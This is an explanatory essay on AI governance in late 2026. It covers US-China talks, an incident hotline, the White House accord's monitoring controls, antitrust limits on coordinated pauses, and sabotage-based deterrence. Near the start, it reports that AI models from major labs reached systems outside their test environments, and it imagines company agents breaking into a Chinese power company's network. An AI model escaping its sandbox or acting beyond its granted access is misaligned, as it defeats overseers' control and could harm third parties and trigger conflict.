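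At the summit, which ended on 25 September, the two governments agreed to continue their dialogue on AI, with another meeting by November, and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a warning would contain. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

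The channel could matter in an emergency. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have disclosed that their models reached systems outside their test environments. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing could not easily tell an accident from an attack, and a quick explanation from Washington might stop them from retaliating. But the US government has to know about the accident first. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, in UTS's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), add that whoever reports a failure is harmed by doing so and may show attackers where systems are weak. They still favour such narrow cooperation, because neither country has to trust the other or slow down.

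The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 but did not agree to limit their missile launchers until 1972. Talks about accidents can help rivals agree on limits later, but a nine-year wait would be far too long if the forecasts of powerful AI before 2030 are right.

### Why Beijing distrusts a slowdown

On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about his claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI. Chinese analysts were harsher in Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology institute in Beijing, called the proposed slowdown a move to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". The article noted that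 Anthropic had recently committed to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's computing services over ten years, which seemed inconsistent with slowing down.

The analysts have a stake in this argument, but arithmetic supports part of it. Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind and both countries halve their speed. The gap in ability stays the same, but Chinese developers now need 14 months to reach today's best American model, so the American lead in time doubles. A common ceiling on ability would shrink that lead, because American developers would reach it and wait while the Chinese caught up. The two governments would therefore prefer different kinds of limit, even if they were equally worried about the danger.

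By the end of the month Beijing had become warmer towards talks. On 28 September Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" but said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump opposes what he calls "globalist" regulation, so the two governments also disagree about who should make any rules.

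### What changed in Shenzhen

In early October, a week after the summit, Trump still opposed going further, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set out a modest programme for the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the countries would share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command. Bessent did not say whether the incident channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

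Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", explaining that superintelligence "may be too super". This was a clear change from October, but he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same press conference he repeated that whoever wins in AI wins, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

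Bessent said the presidents had agreed that a human should always take part in the decision to launch a major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the commitment. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the two governments have not explained how anyone would monitor it and still have to decide which operations count as major.

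A promise to require human approval for each attack would be harder to check than a limit on training. An army can remove that step by changing its software, perhaps within minutes and during a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could also come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human would then approve each attack, as the agreement requires, without really deciding whether to carry it out.

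Trump also told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but in Shenzhen that week he opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the dialogue. The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

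### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September concerns what American companies do on their own premises. Each of its six signatories, the five main American developers and Nvidia, promised four layers of checks, which Mascellino describes:

1. Controls that monitor models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and that stop them from entering other systems in unintended ways.
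2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed with the White House on 3 December to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to adopt minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make it easier to notice if a company does nothing.

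Business Standard points out that the accord creates no government auditor and no common testing method. Each company can hire its own auditor and set its own tests, so Anthropic could not learn from OpenAI's audit whether OpenAI was moving faster.

On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would promote as chair of the G20 in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), his office listed the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, but the list does not include a limit on the speed of AI development.

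The table summarises these measures.

| Measure | What the parties would do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Warn each other of serious AI incidents | Nobody |
| US–China dialogue | Exchange views on risks and ways of testing models | No promise to check |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Keep humans in major military decisions | Nobody so far |
| White House accord | Run four layers of checks in each company | Auditors that the companies choose |
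| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Keep human oversight and disclose risks | Independent checkers, not yet chosen |

None of them limits how fast anyone develops AI. That autumn, the American rule of 16 November on renting chips abroad did affect speed, but Washington imposed it on Chinese companies, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

### When companies may agree among themselves

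American companies could slow down together without waiting for China to do the same, but competition law makes this legally risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of joint research against the harm to competition, but they treat a plain agreement between rivals to limit output as illegal whatever its benefits. Customers who win a private suit can collect three times their losses. If four developers agreed to hold back new models for three months and customers proved that this had cost them $2 billion, the developers would owe $6 billion.

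Good intentions are a weak legal defence for rivals who agree to limit competition. In 1978 a society of American engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its members should not have to compete on price, because cheap work would lead to unsafe buildings. The court ruled that rivals cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who defended an agreement by saying that racing is dangerous would be making almost the same argument.

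A friendly president would not protect AI developers that broke antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to raise prices, and ruled that tacit approval from federal officials would not have excused them. The AI companies that signed the accord have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They can probably discuss testing methods safely, but if they started to discuss release dates, state attorneys general and customers could sue them whatever the White House thought.

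Developers can cooperate in many useful ways without agreeing to a joint delay. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share safety information. Felstead notes that few details are public. Until 2024, official guidelines recognised that cooperation between competitors may benefit customers. In 2024, Anthropic asked the government to explain which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows.

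Felstead suggests that regulators could issue guidance, which is quick but does not bind courts, or that Congress could pass a law modelled on existing protections for sharing information and for joint research. One such law, from 1993, tells courts to weigh the benefits of joint research and limits damages to the actual loss if the partners notify the government. A similar law would suit shared testing better than a pause.

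*Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes how a single auditor might help companies pause without negotiating with one another. Several developers would hire the same auditor, and each would promise to pause if any participant's model failed its tests. A court might still find that the auditor was only relaying an agreement between rivals. A law requiring the pause would remove that legal risk, and some members of Congress want to go further. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote in November that Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

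OpenAI has also made an unusual promise in its charter. If a careful project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. This would end a race at its most dangerous point, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified.

### Sabotage instead of trust

States that cannot trust each other could rely on threats. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw that the rival was about to gain dominance through it. The state might first secretly spoil a training run, then attack a data centre's power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. If every state expected this, none would try to dominate the others. They call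 this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the "mutual assured destruction" that discouraged nuclear war.

An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails. A country that launches a nuclear attack still has to fear retaliation from its victim's surviving submarines, but a country that gains a decisive advantage in AI may leave its victim with no way to respond. Each side would therefore want to launch its system first, even if it was unfinished and unsafe, and the threat meant to prevent a race would speed it up.

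The threat of sabotage deters a state less as the value of dominance rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dominance is worth 100 to a state and that it would lose 50 if its attempt were sabotaged. The state will not try if the chance that its rival detects and stops the attempt is above two-thirds. If dominance is worth 1,000, that chance has to be above 95 percent. If the advantage would fade, as the American nuclear monopoly did, sabotage can deter an attempt more easily, but the attempt is also less dangerous.

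A state that relies on sabotage needs much of the same information about what its rival is doing as a state that relies on a treaty, and a treaty could supply some of it openly. Sabotage also mostly just delays a rival's program. The Stuxnet worm destroyed about a thousand of Iran's centrifuges, which Iran replaced within about a year.

The threat could also start a war by mistake. If a training run in China failed for no obvious reason, officials might suspect American sabotage, especially if they found an American company's agents in the data centre's network. They would have to decide whether to retaliate against a nuclear power, perhaps before anyone in Washington knew what the agents had done.
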